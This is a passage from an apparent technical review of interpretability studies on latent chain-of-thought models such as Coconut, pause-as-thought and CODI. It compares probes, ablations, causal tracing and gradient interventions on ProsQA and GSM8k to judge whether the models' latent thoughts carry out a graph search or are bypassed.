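The candidates are the same with zero thoughts and with one, so the two results can be compared directly. If the first thought expanded the start node, it should improve the choice among that node's children. Coconut goes from 63.8 to 65.1 percent, well within the margin of error, and its entropy rises slightly. The pause model and CODI also hardly change.

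After one thought, the total probability that Coconut assigns to the start node's children rounds to zero. The entropy of 0.47 must therefore describe how this tiny probability is split among the children after rescaling. But in Alex's question, Hao and colleagues found a probability of 0.33 on lempus alone. Two Coconut models with the same curriculum can evidently differ a lot at the step where exploration is supposed to be widest, although one example is not directly comparable to an average over hundreds of questions.

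The perturbed model assigns the same children a total probability of 0.97, with 0.85 on those that lead to the target. It is also recurrent, but its training kept including the early stages. This is good evidence that ordinary Coconut loses the ability to continue from a single thought during training. Some of its apparent uncertainty at the first step may therefore come from too little recent training on that stage, and its later increase in confidence may come from a return to conditions more familiar from training.

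Coconut's clear lead over the base model appears only at the third and fourth depths. Most ProsQA answers lie at those depths, so the target is often among the candidates. A model that had carried the answer since reading the question could give the target a high score once the probe included it. Its probability on correct nodes would rise and its entropy would fall, much as in a search. This pattern therefore does not distinguish the account of Hao and colleagues from that of Rizvi-Martel and colleagues.

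### How much the controls rule out

The signature also appears in the pause model, so it doesn't require recurrence. Coconut may still use recurrence, since two models can produce the same scores in different ways. The pause model might even do its own search across its layers and filler positions. But anyone who cites the signature as evidence that latent thoughts pass a frontier forward has to explain why it also appears in a model that passes nothing forward.

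Training with the perturbed curriculum changes the pattern even though the model keeps the recurrence. The top candidate is correct in about 91 percent of questions at the first depth and 71 percent at the fourth, the opposite of Coconut's trend. The entropy trend reverses less clearly, dropping to 0.32 after two thoughts before rising again. This GPT-2 model has the weakest search signature of the group, but it is the only one that loses a noticeable amount of accuracy without its thoughts.

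Aswal and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a larger and more recent model, and the main result held. From one thought to four, entropy fell from 0.49 to 0.27 in Coconut and from 0.52 to 0.17 in the pause model. By the end, both models picked a correct candidate in over 90 percent of questions.

The reversal did not hold in the perturbed Llama model, where entropy fell from 0.44 to 0.22 and the top candidate was correct in 91 percent of questions at both the first and fourth depths. Mixing the stages can therefore change the signature, but the effect depends on the underlying model. The Llama trained only on written solutions, with no latent training, also became more certain and more accurate with depth. Its entropy fell from 0.33 to 0.18, and its top candidate improved from 88.7 to 96.2 percent correct.

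Attention to a thought is also poor evidence that the thought contains reasoning. Aswal and colleagues measured how much attention goes to the thoughts from the position that starts the answer. In GPT-2 on ProsQA, Coconut and CODI put little attention on their thoughts, whereas the pause model and the perturbed Coconut attend to theirs. The base and written-reasoning models also put considerable attention on thought positions, which were absent from their training. Coconut gets its search-like scores even though it attends mostly to other positions when it answers.

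### How much the thoughts change

If a model is searching, its latent thoughts should change from step to step, and in a different way for each question. Aswal and colleagues check this by splitting the variance of the thoughts into three parts. The first differs between questions but stays constant across steps, the second differs between steps but is the same for every question, and the third depends on the combination of question and step. A moving frontier has to appear in the third part, because Tom's second frontier contains different nodes from his first and different nodes from Alex's.

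| GPT-2 model | Constant within a question | Same step in every question | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause-as-thought | 98.7% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Coconut | 68.9% | 22.6% | 8.5% |
| Perturbed Coconut | 0.4% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| CODI | 7.4% | 89.8% | 2.8% |

Coconut's 8.5 percent seems to leave little room for a search. Aswal and colleagues also found that copying the previous thought predicts the next one about as well as any function they fitted to the data. One would expect both results if the model carried a finished answer forward.

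However, thoughts would also change slowly in a search that stores every reached node. In the hand-built construction by Zhu and colleagues, Tom's thoughts would keep all earlier nodes and stop changing after the third. Over six thoughts, about 86 percent of their squared length would come from a constant part and 14 percent from a changing part. The split in Coconut is about 89 to 11, after removing the part that is the same for every question. The variance therefore doesn't rule out a stored reachable set. It fits badly with a model that keeps only the frontier, because that model's first three thoughts would have no nodes in common.

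The remainder is 8.5 percent in Coconut and 0.7 percent in the pause model, and this gap is one of the few signs that recurrence changes anything on this task. It is weak evidence of a search, because the remainder could include any change that depends on the question. The gap also disappears in Llama-3.2, where the remainder is about 8 percent in Coconut and 10 percent in the pause model.

### Depth order and the training schedule

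*Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* examines the order in which nodes gain support. In its example, nodes close to the start gain support first, then deeper nodes, and then the candidate answers, which looks like an advancing frontier. But the analysis is mainly of the symbolic Coconut model by Zhu and colleagues, which was trained on ProsQA from random weights, so it can't refute the probe results from fine-tuned GPT-2.

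This order is evidence against an early answer in that symbolic model. The target is the deepest node on the gold path, so an early answer would give it support before the shallower nodes. It is harder to tell whether the model is searching or following a trained output schedule, because training rewards it for naming the gold nodes in the same order. In the Tom example, a model that named terpus, brimpus and lempus at the trained steps would produce this order without representing any other node.

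Including nodes from wrong branches helps only partly. A model that has learned to name a node two hops away but can't tell which one is on the gold path will raise fompus, gerpus and lorpus along with brimpus at the second step. The depths would be in the right order even if the model worked out each set from the question without using the previous thought. A better test would leave out the gold path, look for nodes deep in wrong branches, and run the same analysis on a pause model.

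The analysis divides the latent steps into three overlapping stages. First, new nodes gain support at increasing depth. The model then redistributes support among nodes that have already appeared, and finally revises its preference among the answers. In the last stage, some trajectories recover the correct answer and others lose it, with little net gain.

A completed breadth-first search shouldn't produce these late reversals, because it has nothing left to revise once it has reached every available node. But the symbolic model ran for six steps after training on solutions of three or four, so the reversals may only show how it behaves past the end of its training schedule. An intervention in the same work provides stronger evidence. Replacing one early thought with its most likely token delayed the correct answer, while a random change of similar size mostly did not.

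## What happens when latent thoughts are removed, replaced or patched

Probing doesn't change a latent thought, so it can't show whether the answer depends on that thought. To test this, researchers have trained models without latent thoughts, deleted the thoughts from trained models, overwritten them, and copied them from one question into another. In pretrained models fine-tuned on ProsQA, most of these changes leave almost every answer the same, and researchers disagree about what that means.

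### Coconut's own ablation table

Hao and colleagues trained several versions of GPT-2 that differ in two ways: whether training followed the staged curriculum, and what comes between the question and the answer. Their ProsQA accuracies, in percent, fit into a small grid:

| Between question and answer | With the staged curriculum | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| latent thoughts | 97.0 ± 0.3 (Coconut) | 76.1 ± 0.2 |
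| filler tokens | 96.6 ± 0.8 (pause-as-thought) | 75.9 ± 0.7 |
| nothing | 95.5 ± 1.1 | 76.7 ± 1.0 |

The curriculum adds 19 to 21 points in every row. Latent thoughts add 1.5 points when the model is trained with the curriculum, which is seven or eight of the 500 test questions, and nothing when it is trained without it. A GPT-2 that writes out its reasoning scores 77.5 percent, about the same as the models in the right-hand column.

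The best ProsQA score in the paper, 98.2 percent, comes from iCoT, a method with no latent thoughts. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) introduced the method, which deletes the written solution from the front, a few tokens at a time, until only the answer remains. Hao and colleagues suggest that this finer schedule may explain iCoT's small lead over their own version without thoughts.

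On GSM8k, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, GPT-2 trained with the curriculum scores 34.1 percent with latent thoughts, 24.1 percent with filler tokens and 21.6 percent with neither. The recurrence therefore adds about ten points on GSM8k, but it adds little on ProsQA beyond the effect of the curriculum.

Hao and colleagues conclude that a model still needs guidance from written steps to learn latent reasoning. But they also call tree search a basic reason why Coconut's ProsQA accuracy rises with more thoughts. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the grid, in which a model with no thoughts gets nearly all of the improvement.

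The grid can't separate the benefit of seeing written steps from the benefit of removing them gradually, because the models without the curriculum never see a written solution. It also compares models that were trained separately, so a GPT-2 that never had latent thoughts may have learned to solve the task without them, while Coconut learned to rely on them. Only an intervention on Coconut itself can rule that out.

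### Deleting the thoughts from a trained model

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues ran a no-latent evaluation on four fine-tuned Coconut models. They removed all the latent thoughts, then compared the probabilities each model gave to the two candidate answers.

| Model | With thoughts | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 98.7% | 98.0% |
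| SmolLM2-1.7B | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The GPT-2 accuracy matches the reported accuracy on the 300 validation questions. On a set of that size, the largest drop, 1.0 point, is three questions. The test scores only two candidates, so a model can't fail by naming a third concept. This may make the accuracy figures without latent thoughts slightly too high.

Aswal and colleagues repeated the removal on the 500 test questions with their own GPT-2 Coconut. Only one answer changed in correctness, which lowered accuracy from 98.0 to 97.8 percent. No answer changed in correctness in their Llama-3.2-1B versions of Coconut, its perturbed variant, CODI and pause-as-thought.

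These results seem to contradict Hao and colleagues' finding that accuracy rises with the number of thoughts, but the model had a different task in each experiment. When Hao and colleagues cut the thoughts short, they had the model write the remaining steps in words, and a model can make mistakes while writing that it wouldn't make if it answered immediately. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues had the model answer immediately. Together, the experiments suggest that Coconut's accuracy gain on ProsQA comes more from not writing the steps than from thinking them in vectors.

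### The 17 questions that seem to need thoughts

The GPT-2 of Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gets 17 of the 500 test questions (3.4 percent) right only with its latent thoughts. They propose that thoughts sometimes help because, when the target starts with a low probability, repeated passes may raise that probability through positive feedback.

It isn't obvious how 17 such questions fit with an average drop of zero. Removal may also fix about as many answers as it breaks, but Rizvi-Martel and colleagues don't report how many it fixes. This can't explain the zero drop on the validation set if removal breaks 3.4 percent of answers there too. That would be about ten of the 300 questions, and removal could fix at most three, because the model already gets 297 right with its thoughts.

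Chance would not often produce a gap that large. The test questions may include more hard cases, or the two counts may be based on different scoring rules. If removal fixed none of the test answers, accuracy on the test set would drop by 3.4 points. That is still small, but it is more than the 1.0-point maximum that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues give.

The number of questions that Coconut answers correctly only with its thoughts also seems to vary between copies of the model. Aswal and colleagues found only one such question for their Coconut among the same 500. The 17 questions may therefore reflect one training run more than any property of the graphs. One could test this by checking whether several Coconut models fail on the same questions without their thoughts, and whether those questions have longer solutions or more branches.

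### Arithmetic as a check on the test

A test that never shows an effect could be insensitive. But Aswal and colleagues also removed the thoughts from GPT-2 models they had trained on GSM8k, and this had a large effect.

| GPT-2 model | ProsQA with thoughts | ProsQA without | GSM8k with thoughts | GSM8k without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause-as-thought | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
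| Perturbed Coconut | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

Coconut loses 28 points on arithmetic when its latent thoughts are removed. The same kind of removal can therefore reveal dependence on latent thoughts in a model with the same architecture and a similar curriculum.

The 28-point drop measures more than the information in the thoughts. A GPT-2 that Hao and colleagues trained to answer GSM8k questions directly scored 16.5 percent, more than twice Coconut's score without its thoughts. Thoughts were always present in the last part of Coconut's training, so it probably loses some accuracy simply because the input differs from what it was trained on.

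Removing latent thoughts takes away both the vectors the model feeds back and positions at which it can compute. In the Llama-3.2 models, pause-as-thought, whose filler tokens feed nothing back, falls from 26.8 to 3.9 percent on GSM8k when those tokens are removed. This is slightly more than Coconut's fall from 33.2 to 12.1 percent. A drop after removal is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on the recurrence in particular.

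Removing the latent thoughts from the perturbed Coconut raises its accuracy on GSM8k, bringing it close to the 41.9 percent of the model that writes out its reasoning, but lowers its accuracy on ProsQA. Its training kept mixing in other stages, including complete written solutions, so without latent thoughts it probably writes out its reasoning instead. That could explain part of the loss on ProsQA, where written reasoning does much worse. If so, the one fine-tuned model here that appears to need its thoughts on ProsQA may just be switching to a less accurate way of answering when they are removed.

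### Replacing thoughts with averages

Overwriting a thought avoids some of these problems because the position stays in place. Aswal and colleagues split the thoughts' variance into three parts, then removed one part at a time or kept only one.

The most informative version replaces the thought at each step with the average thought at that step across the training data, so every question gets the same six vectors. These vectors can't encode a frontier because they contain nothing about the particular question's graph. The model can still use the thought positions to process the question, so the change roughly turns Coconut into a pause model at test time.

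Coconut's accuracy on ProsQA holds up when only the shared part is kept, as it does under all the other replacements. On GSM8k, keeping only the shared part hurts the GPT-2 models more than any other replacement. The ProsQA result considerably strengthens the removal result, because it means that fine-tuned Coconut doesn't need question-specific content in its fed-back vectors to answer ProsQA questions, even when it has its usual number of positions.

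Pause-as-thought behaves differently. It answers ProsQA questions just as well when Aswal and colleagues delete its filler tokens, but its accuracy drops when they keep the tokens and overwrite the question-specific part of the hidden states there. Misleading content at these positions can therefore harm the model's answers even though it doesn't need the positions to answer correctly.

### Replacing a thought with a word

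*Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* describes a replacement that tests superposition more directly. The researchers stop the model at an early latent step and apply the output layer to find the most likely token. They add that token to the context as ordinary input and let latent reasoning continue. If the latent thought held several branches, the token should preserve only one.

In Tom's question, the first latent thought might hold both terpus and dumpus. Adding "dumpus" would commit the model to a dead end, but adding "terpus" should do little harm because the solution runs through it. A delay after adding "terpus" would therefore be the more interesting result, but the analysis doesn't separate the two cases.

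Inserting the token delayed the correct answer, while changing the vector by a similar amount mostly did not, so the size of the change alone doesn't explain the delay. But the intervention also added a token to the context, which this control did not. A better control would insert some other token, such as the name of a node that Tom can't reach.

The result comes mainly from the symbolic model trained from random weights, so it is weak evidence about fine-tuned GPT-2. The test would also need changes to work on GPT-2, because the most likely token at a latent position can be the marker that introduces the answer. Inserting that marker would prompt the model to answer without committing it to a branch. A researcher would have to choose only among node names and insert all the tokens of the chosen name.

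### Causal tracing

Instead of taking information away, a researcher can add it and see whether the right answer comes back. Causal tracing, a method that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where a model stores facts, does this with three runs of the model. Aswal and colleagues adapted it to latent thoughts:

1. In the clean run, the model answers the original question.
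2. In the corrupted run, it gets a different question from the data set, with a different answer.
3. In the patched run, it gets the different question again, but the researchers overwrite the hidden state at one site with the hidden state from the clean run.

A site $s$ is one position at one layer. To measure how far each run departs from the clean one, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ. They average it over the tokens of the answer, leaving out fixed formatting. The indirect effect of a site is then

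$$\mathrm{IE}(s) = 1 - \frac{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{patched}}(s)}{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

An indirect effect of 1 means the patch fully restores the clean output, 0 means it restores nothing, and a negative value means it makes the output worse. For Coconut on ProsQA, the corrupted run has an average divergence of 15.3. Patching all six thoughts together lowers it only to 14.2, an indirect effect of $1 - 14.2/15.3$, or about 7 percent.

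The following percentages come from their average divergences for the GPT-2 Coconut models in the same way:

| What the patch restores | ProsQA | GSM8k |
|---|---|---|
| the whole question | 90% | 52% |
| the most effective single token of the question | 65% | 42% |
| the marker before the thoughts | 7% | 21% |
| all six thoughts | 7% | 69% |
| the marker after the thoughts | 8% | 12% |

On ProsQA, the six thoughts together restore 7 percent, which is no more than either of the markers around them restores. Nearly all of this comes from the sixth thought, and each of the first five restores less than 1 percent alone. On GSM8k, the thoughts restore more than the whole question does, so they can override a question that has a different answer.

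The high figure for the whole question is weak evidence about where the model computes its answer. Patching every question position at an early layer comes close to giving the model its original question back, so it would recover the answer wherever the later computation takes place. The low figure for the thoughts is more informative, because it suggests that the model gets its ProsQA answer from the question positions when it starts to write.

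The patching result also bears on the answer that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found early in the latent thoughts by direct projection. If the model took its final answer from those thoughts, patching them should have restored it. The early answer may instead be a by-product that has little effect on the final one, though the two groups trained separate copies of GPT-2, which may behave differently.

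This test is problematic as evidence against a search because the corrupted question has its own pair of candidates. Suppose that Tom's thoughts hold every node he can reach, including lempus, and that the question in the patched run is whether Alex is a yimpus or a rompus. In the hand-built construction by Zhu and colleagues, a node wins only if it is both in the thought and among the candidates. Lempus would be in the thought but not among the candidates, so it would only tie with other nodes. A model that searched exactly as in the construction could therefore fail to restore "lempus".

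GSM8k doesn't have this problem, because its questions contain no candidate answers and a latent thought can encode the number itself. So the strong result on GSM8k doesn't fully show that the test would detect a search on ProsQA.

A fairer version would use pairs of questions with the same candidates, such as Tom's question before and after an edit that makes scrompus the correct answer. A patch from the original question could then restore "lempus" even if the thoughts only helped the model choose between the two candidates. The single-sentence edits in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* would provide such pairs.

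### Pushing thoughts in sensitive directions

Causal tracing moves a whole vector, so it could miss a small part of a thought that strongly affects the answer. Aswal and colleagues used gradients to look for such parts. The gradient of the loss with respect to a thought is the direction in which a small change to the thought would raise the loss fastest. They computed a gradient $g_{i,t}$ for each question $i$ and thought $t$, and stacked the gradients for each $t$ into a matrix. They then used singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of vectors, to identify the few directions that account for 95 percent of the gradients' total squared length.

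With these directions as the columns of a matrix $B_t$, the part of a thought $h$ that lies along them is $B_tB_t^\top h$. The intervention rescales that part by a factor $\alpha$:

$$h \leftarrow h + (\alpha - 1)\,B_tB_t^\top h.$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 erases the sensitive part, 1 leaves the thought unchanged, and values above 1 amplify the sensitive part. The control applies the same scaling to an equal number of random directions.

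In the ProsQA Coconut, erasing about 12 of the 768 dimensions does not change the correctness of any of 500 answers. In the GSM8k Coconut, erasing about 127 dimensions cuts accuracy from 35.7 to 9.2 percent, nearly as low as deleting the thoughts altogether. Erasing random directions instead leaves accuracy at 34.6 percent.

Amplification does change ProsQA answers, but only when it is extreme. The table gives the percentage of answers that change in the GPT-2 models:

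| Factor $\alpha$ | Coconut, sensitive | Coconut, random | Pause, sensitive | Pause, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 25 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 17.2 | 0.3 | 29.6 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 34.4 | 1.2 | 49.4 | 1.1 |

Aswal and colleagues take this as evidence that the thoughts still have some influence on the answer. They got a similar pattern when they computed the gradients from the model's own prediction instead of the correct answer.

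The random control shows that the model is more sensitive to some directions than to others, and that multiplying part of a vector by 100 isn't enough by itself to break the model. The sensitive part of a Coconut thought has only 2.6 percent of the thought's length, so multiplying it by 100 makes it 2.6 times as long as the original thought. Twelve random directions should contain about 12 percent of the length, so the same factor gives a push nearly five times as large, yet this changes only 1.2 percent of answers.

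The same results show that this sensitivity matters little in normal use. An ordinary thought has only a small component in these directions, and multiplying that component by ten changes the answer to one question in 500. The experiment shows that someone could steer the answer through the thoughts, but not that the thoughts normally steer it.

The sensitivity doesn't depend on recurrence either, because the pause model's answers change more often than Coconut's at every factor in the table. Only about 1 percent of CODI's answers change, even at a factor of 100. In the perturbed Coconut model, perturbing random directions does more harm than perturbing the sensitive ones, and changes every answer at a factor of 10. Aswal and colleagues suggest that the influence of Coconut's thoughts is spread over many directions.

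Coconut's full thoughts on ProsQA barely change from one step to the next. Within the sensitive directions, however, a small neural network predicts the next thought better than copying the previous one does, so that part keeps changing. Some computation could therefore be happening in a small part of the vector. The gradients show which directions have influence, but not what those directions represent. They might hold graph nodes, or just the model's confidence in its answer.

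### Bypassed thoughts or redundant ones

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that a fine-tuned Coconut bypasses its thoughts on ProsQA. Aswal and colleagues attribute similar conclusions to two other studies, *Do Latent Tokens Think?* by Zhang, Tang and colleagues, and *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) by Cui, Dai and colleagues. Aswal and colleagues report that both studies found that performance persists when latent states are perturbed or ablated, took this as a sign that models don't use their thoughts, and proposed stronger supervision as the remedy.

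Aswal and colleagues object to the inference because removing thoughts tests only whether they are necessary. They say a backup circuit could take over, citing *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), which reports this kind of self-repair in language models. A Coconut model might use its thoughts whenever it has them and answer directly from the question when it doesn't.

Deleting the pause model's filler positions is harmless but overwriting them isn't, which shows that this distinction is real. Aswal and colleagues argue that how much influence a thought has depends on the task, the model and the direction within the thought. They add that making a model depend more on its thoughts, for example through stronger supervision, wouldn't prove that the thoughts contain faithful reasoning.

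In their own measurements, though, Coconut's latent thoughts have little influence on its ProsQA answers. Replacing the thoughts with averages does no harm, patching them restores almost nothing, and only extreme amplification has much effect. "Bypassed" fits the evidence well as a description of how the model normally gets its answer, but it overstates the case if it means that the thoughts can't affect the answer at all.

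Redundancy also wouldn't save the original claim that a search in the latent thoughts explains why Coconut beats written reasoning on ProsQA. If the model has a second route that is just as accurate, any search in the thoughts makes almost no difference to the score.

Interventions put a model in situations it never met in training, and both sides have to allow for this. When accuracy falls after removal, the unfamiliar input may be to blame, and it probably explains part of the drop on GSM8k. It can't explain accuracy that stays at 98 percent, because unfamiliar input would be expected to lower accuracy. Extreme amplifications are the most exposed to this problem. In the Llama-3.2 pause model, almost nothing happens until the factor reaches 100, and then many answers change at once. Aswal and colleagues suspect this is an artefact of vectors unlike any that the model normally produces. They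 also caution that several mechanisms can fit the same intervention, so influence on the answer is necessary evidence for a mechanism but doesn't prove it.

None of these experiments rules out a search inside the layers while the model reads the question. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues say that their results concern only the external thoughts, and that the model may have internalized the steps. The experiments also don't completely exclude a redundant search in the thoughts. To look for one, a researcher could disable the other route by letting Coconut form its thoughts normally, then blocking its attention to the graph's edges when it answers, while keeping the two candidates in view. If Tom's thoughts hold lempus and not scrompus, the model should still choose correctly more often than chance. A model whose thoughts carried only a finished answer would also pass this test, so if Coconut passed,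 the researcher would also need to erase single nodes, such as brimpus from the second thought, and see whether lempus disappears from the third.

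## What probes and ablations show in models trained from scratch

A fine-tuned GPT-2 answers ProsQA questions just as well without its latent thoughts, but many small models trained from random weights lose most of their accuracy without them. The latent thoughts in these small models also follow the search frontier outward through the graph. These results are the best evidence that models can use latent thoughts to search, although the largest reported drop in accuracy probably overstates how much the answer depends on the thoughts.

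### Two layers on symbolic questions

Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer and hidden states of 768 numbers. Its questions were in the symbolic format and took three or four hops to solve. With Coconut, the model reached nearly 100 percent accuracy. Two-layer models that wrote out their reasoning or answered directly solved only about 75 percent, and a 12-layer model that wrote out its reasoning reached 83 percent.

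A two-layer model reaches 75 percent when it answers directly, without any thoughts, so Coconut adds roughly 20 to 25 points. Some of that gain may come from the curriculum, which added 19 points in fine-tuned GPT-2 even with nothing between the question and the answer. The two-layer comparison includes neither that control nor a pause-as-thought model.

The node numbers could also have helped the model. If the symbolic data keep nodes in the order the generator added them, a high number suggests a node far from the start. In their later paper on training dynamics, Zhu and colleagues shuffled the node numbers in training and testing to prevent this kind of bias. Their model still answered 96.2 percent of the questions correctly, so its accuracy didn't depend on the numbering.

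### Which edges receive attention

Zhu and colleagues checked whether the second layer expands the search as it does in the hand-built construction. The table gives the mean attention per edge, summed over the eight heads. Each head's attention weights sum to 1, so the total across all positions is 8.

| Edges whose source node is | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not reachable | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
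| reachable | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| on the frontier | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| on the frontier, with the edge on the gold path | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

Zhu and colleagues define the frontier at step $i$ as the nodes exactly $i$ hops from the start. But at step 1 the values for reachable and frontier edges are identical, which makes sense only if the start node is the only reachable source. Step 1 must therefore be the computation that expands the start node to produce the first thought. In the question of whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus, the frontier edges at step 1 are Tom→terpus and Tom→dumpus, and the gold edge is Tom→terpus. At step 2 the frontier edges are the four edges out of terpus.

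At step 1, a frontier edge gets about 53 times as much attention as an unreachable one, but at step 4 it gets only about 5 times as much. Attention is also very uneven across frontier edges at step 4, with a mean of 0.61 and a standard deviation of 0.95. Edges on the gold path average 2.23. If they made up a quarter of the frontier edges, the others would average only 0.07, less than an unreachable edge. If they made up a sixth, the others would average 0.29. The search is clearly broad at first, but we can't tell from these averages whether it is still broad at the last hop.

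The training dynamics provide stronger evidence of search. After the second training stage began, Zhu and colleagues found a gap in attention scores between frontier edges and other edges for the third and fourth thoughts too, although the model had been trained to produce at most two. A general expansion step could explain this gap because the model could apply it to any thought, as a search requires, whereas memorizing which depth to name after each number of thoughts would not explain it.

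### What the thoughts contain

Zhu and colleagues found similar inner products between thoughts and node embeddings in three training runs, and the table gives the averages. Here step $i$ does refer to nodes up to $i$ hops away, because they measured the finished thought.

| Nodes | Thought 1 | Thought 2 | Thought 3 | Thought 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not reachable | −0.32 | −0.15 | −0.03 | −0.25 |
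| reachable | 3.64 | 1.45 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| frontier | 5.20 | 2.59 | 2.02 | 2.23 |
| frontier, on the gold path | 6.59 | 4.85 | 5.96 | 9.35 |

The construction stores every reachable node with equal weight, but the trained models come closer to storing only the frontier. As a rough estimate, combining the table's averages with the numbers of frontier and reachable nodes in Tom's graph would give the older nodes scores of about 0.5, −0.1 and 0.4 after one, two and three hops, close to those of unreachable nodes.

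The same counts suggest that the first two thoughts hold real alternatives. Frontier nodes off the gold path would score about 3.8 in the first thought and 1.8 in the second, well above anything outside the frontier. In the fourth thought, the score of these off-path nodes depends heavily on how many there are, as it does for attention. If they outnumbered gold nodes by three to one, they would score about −0.1.

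Some narrowing at the end is to be expected, because in a four-hop question the gold node at the fourth hop is the target, which the question names as a candidate. A model can pick it out by checking which candidate is reachable, without planning a path. Zhu and colleagues found three attention routes by which their models bring in the candidates, depending on the training run and settings. In one, the thoughts copy the candidates in the first layer. A high score for the target in the last thought may therefore come partly from the question.

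### Training on random frontier nodes

The gold nodes stand out even at hops where the question doesn't name them. The curriculum is an obvious possible explanation, because it trains the model to name a gold node at every stage. Zhu and colleagues tested this explanation with Coconut-BFS, the variant trained to name random frontier nodes instead.

Coconut-BFS also answers nearly every question correctly, and its thoughts have a similar pattern of inner products. Gold nodes still score higher than other frontier nodes, even though the intermediate training stages no longer favour them. The ordinary model also gives extra weight to frontier nodes that its intermediate targets never included.

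The preference for gold nodes therefore doesn't need gold-path supervision at every step. But Coconut-BFS still gets information about the correct path, because its final stages train it to give the right answer. Errors in its answer pass back through all the thoughts and can strengthen the nodes that lead to the right one. The graph's structure may also help distinguish the gold path. For example, a gold node before the last hop always has an outgoing edge, whereas a wrong branch may already have ended.

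The frontier in Coconut-BFS is weaker evidence of search than the one in ordinary Coconut, because its training targets require a frontier, whereas ordinary Coconut learns one from single paths. Even in ordinary Coconut, the spread across branches could reflect uncertainty about which one is correct. The contents of the thoughts are consistent with search, but the claim that the model computes each frontier from the previous one depends more on the attention results.

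The token-replacement experiment in *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning*, on the same kind of model, supports the same conclusion. A more specific test would add rorpus, a node that Tom can't reach, to the first thought. The graph has an edge from rorpus to scrompus, so if the model expands whatever its thought contains, scrompus should appear in the second thought.

### The replication by Rizvi-Martel and colleagues

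Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained similar two-layer models and read them by direct projection. On four-step questions, the correct next node has the largest share at the intermediate steps, but its wrong neighbours still have a substantial share. Unlike in fine-tuned GPT-2, the target doesn't dominate from the start.

These models are trained to put the correct next node ahead of the others, so its lead is less informative than the share that goes to the wrong neighbours. That share shows that the model doesn't settle on one branch before it has to, but it could reflect either a parallel search or uncertainty about which node the solution contains.

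They also trained a model on complete written solutions before applying the latent curriculum. The pattern remained, with slightly more probability on the correct next node. Training to predict single tokens is therefore not enough by itself to remove the alternatives, at least in a small model trained only on graph questions.

### The fall from 94.5 to 13.8 percent

Removing the latent thoughts from the two-layer model cuts its accuracy from 94.5 to 13.8 percent. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that the thoughts are necessary for its performance. But guessing between the two candidates would give 50 percent accuracy, so a return to guessing can't by itself explain the drop.

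The scoring method could explain this. If the evaluation compared only the two candidates, the model would be choosing the wrong one 86 percent of the time, which would require it to distinguish between them. More likely, the evaluation takes the top token from the whole vocabulary and counts any node other than the correct one as a mistake. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues describe two-candidate scoring for their fine-tuned models but don't say how they scored the models trained from scratch. They follow the set-up of Zhu and colleagues, who define the answer as the top token over the whole vocabulary. Results from models with hidden states of only eight numbers also support this reading. These models score between 25 and 41 percent with their thoughts in place, while random guessing between two candidates should score about 50 percent.

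If the scoring covers the whole vocabulary, part of the drop may come from the model naming a different node. The curriculum trains the model to name the first node on the gold path when no thoughts are fed back. For Tom's question it would output terpus, which would count as wrong even if the model could distinguish lempus from scrompus. This is an inference from the training procedure. Counting how many of the wrong outputs are first-hop nodes would test it.

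The result also depends on whether the evaluation keeps the marker that prompts an answer. With that marker and no thoughts, the hand-built construction would give equal weight to four tokens: the start node, the two candidates and the marker. Breaking the tie at random would give 25 percent accuracy, or 50 percent if the scoring compared only the two candidates, though the model would be guessing in both cases.

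Not every model changes its output in this way. A narrow 12-layer model still scores 70.0 percent on average without its thoughts, so it must usually name the correct candidate. The models that depend on their thoughts may be the ones that use the number of thoughts to determine what to output, which would exaggerate the contrast between them and the models that don't depend on their thoughts.

The 13.8 percent here and the 99.0 percent for fine-tuned GPT-2 without its thoughts are therefore not directly comparable. Random guessing gets 50 percent on the fine-tuned model's test and could score close to zero on this one. The fairest available comparison is with the separately trained two-layer model that answers directly, which scores about 75 percent. By that comparison, latent thoughts and their curriculum add about 20 points, not 80. They still seem to matter much more here than in fine-tuned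 GPT-2.

### Three more runs at each depth

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the hidden state size at 768. Their main text reports one run per depth, and an appendix gives the mean and standard deviation of three runs. All values are percentages.

| Layers | Main text, with thoughts | Main text, without | Three runs, with thoughts | Three runs, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
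| 2 | 94.5 | 13.8 | 96.0 ± 0.9 | 30.9 ± 8.4 |
| 4 | 96.2 | 16.0 | 96.9 ± 1.2 | 33.2 ± 25.0 |
| 8 | 95.2 | 53.0 | 83.4 ± 2.5 | 67.9 ± 5.5 |
| 12 | 91.2 | 34.1 | 71.7 ± 8.8 | 54.4 ± 23.4 |

The 13.8 percent result lies two standard deviations below the mean of the three runs, too far for it to be one of them. The 8- and 12-layer models in the main text are also much more accurate than the three-run averages. The four-layer average without thoughts combines one run that scored 61.8 percent with two that must have averaged about 19 percent.

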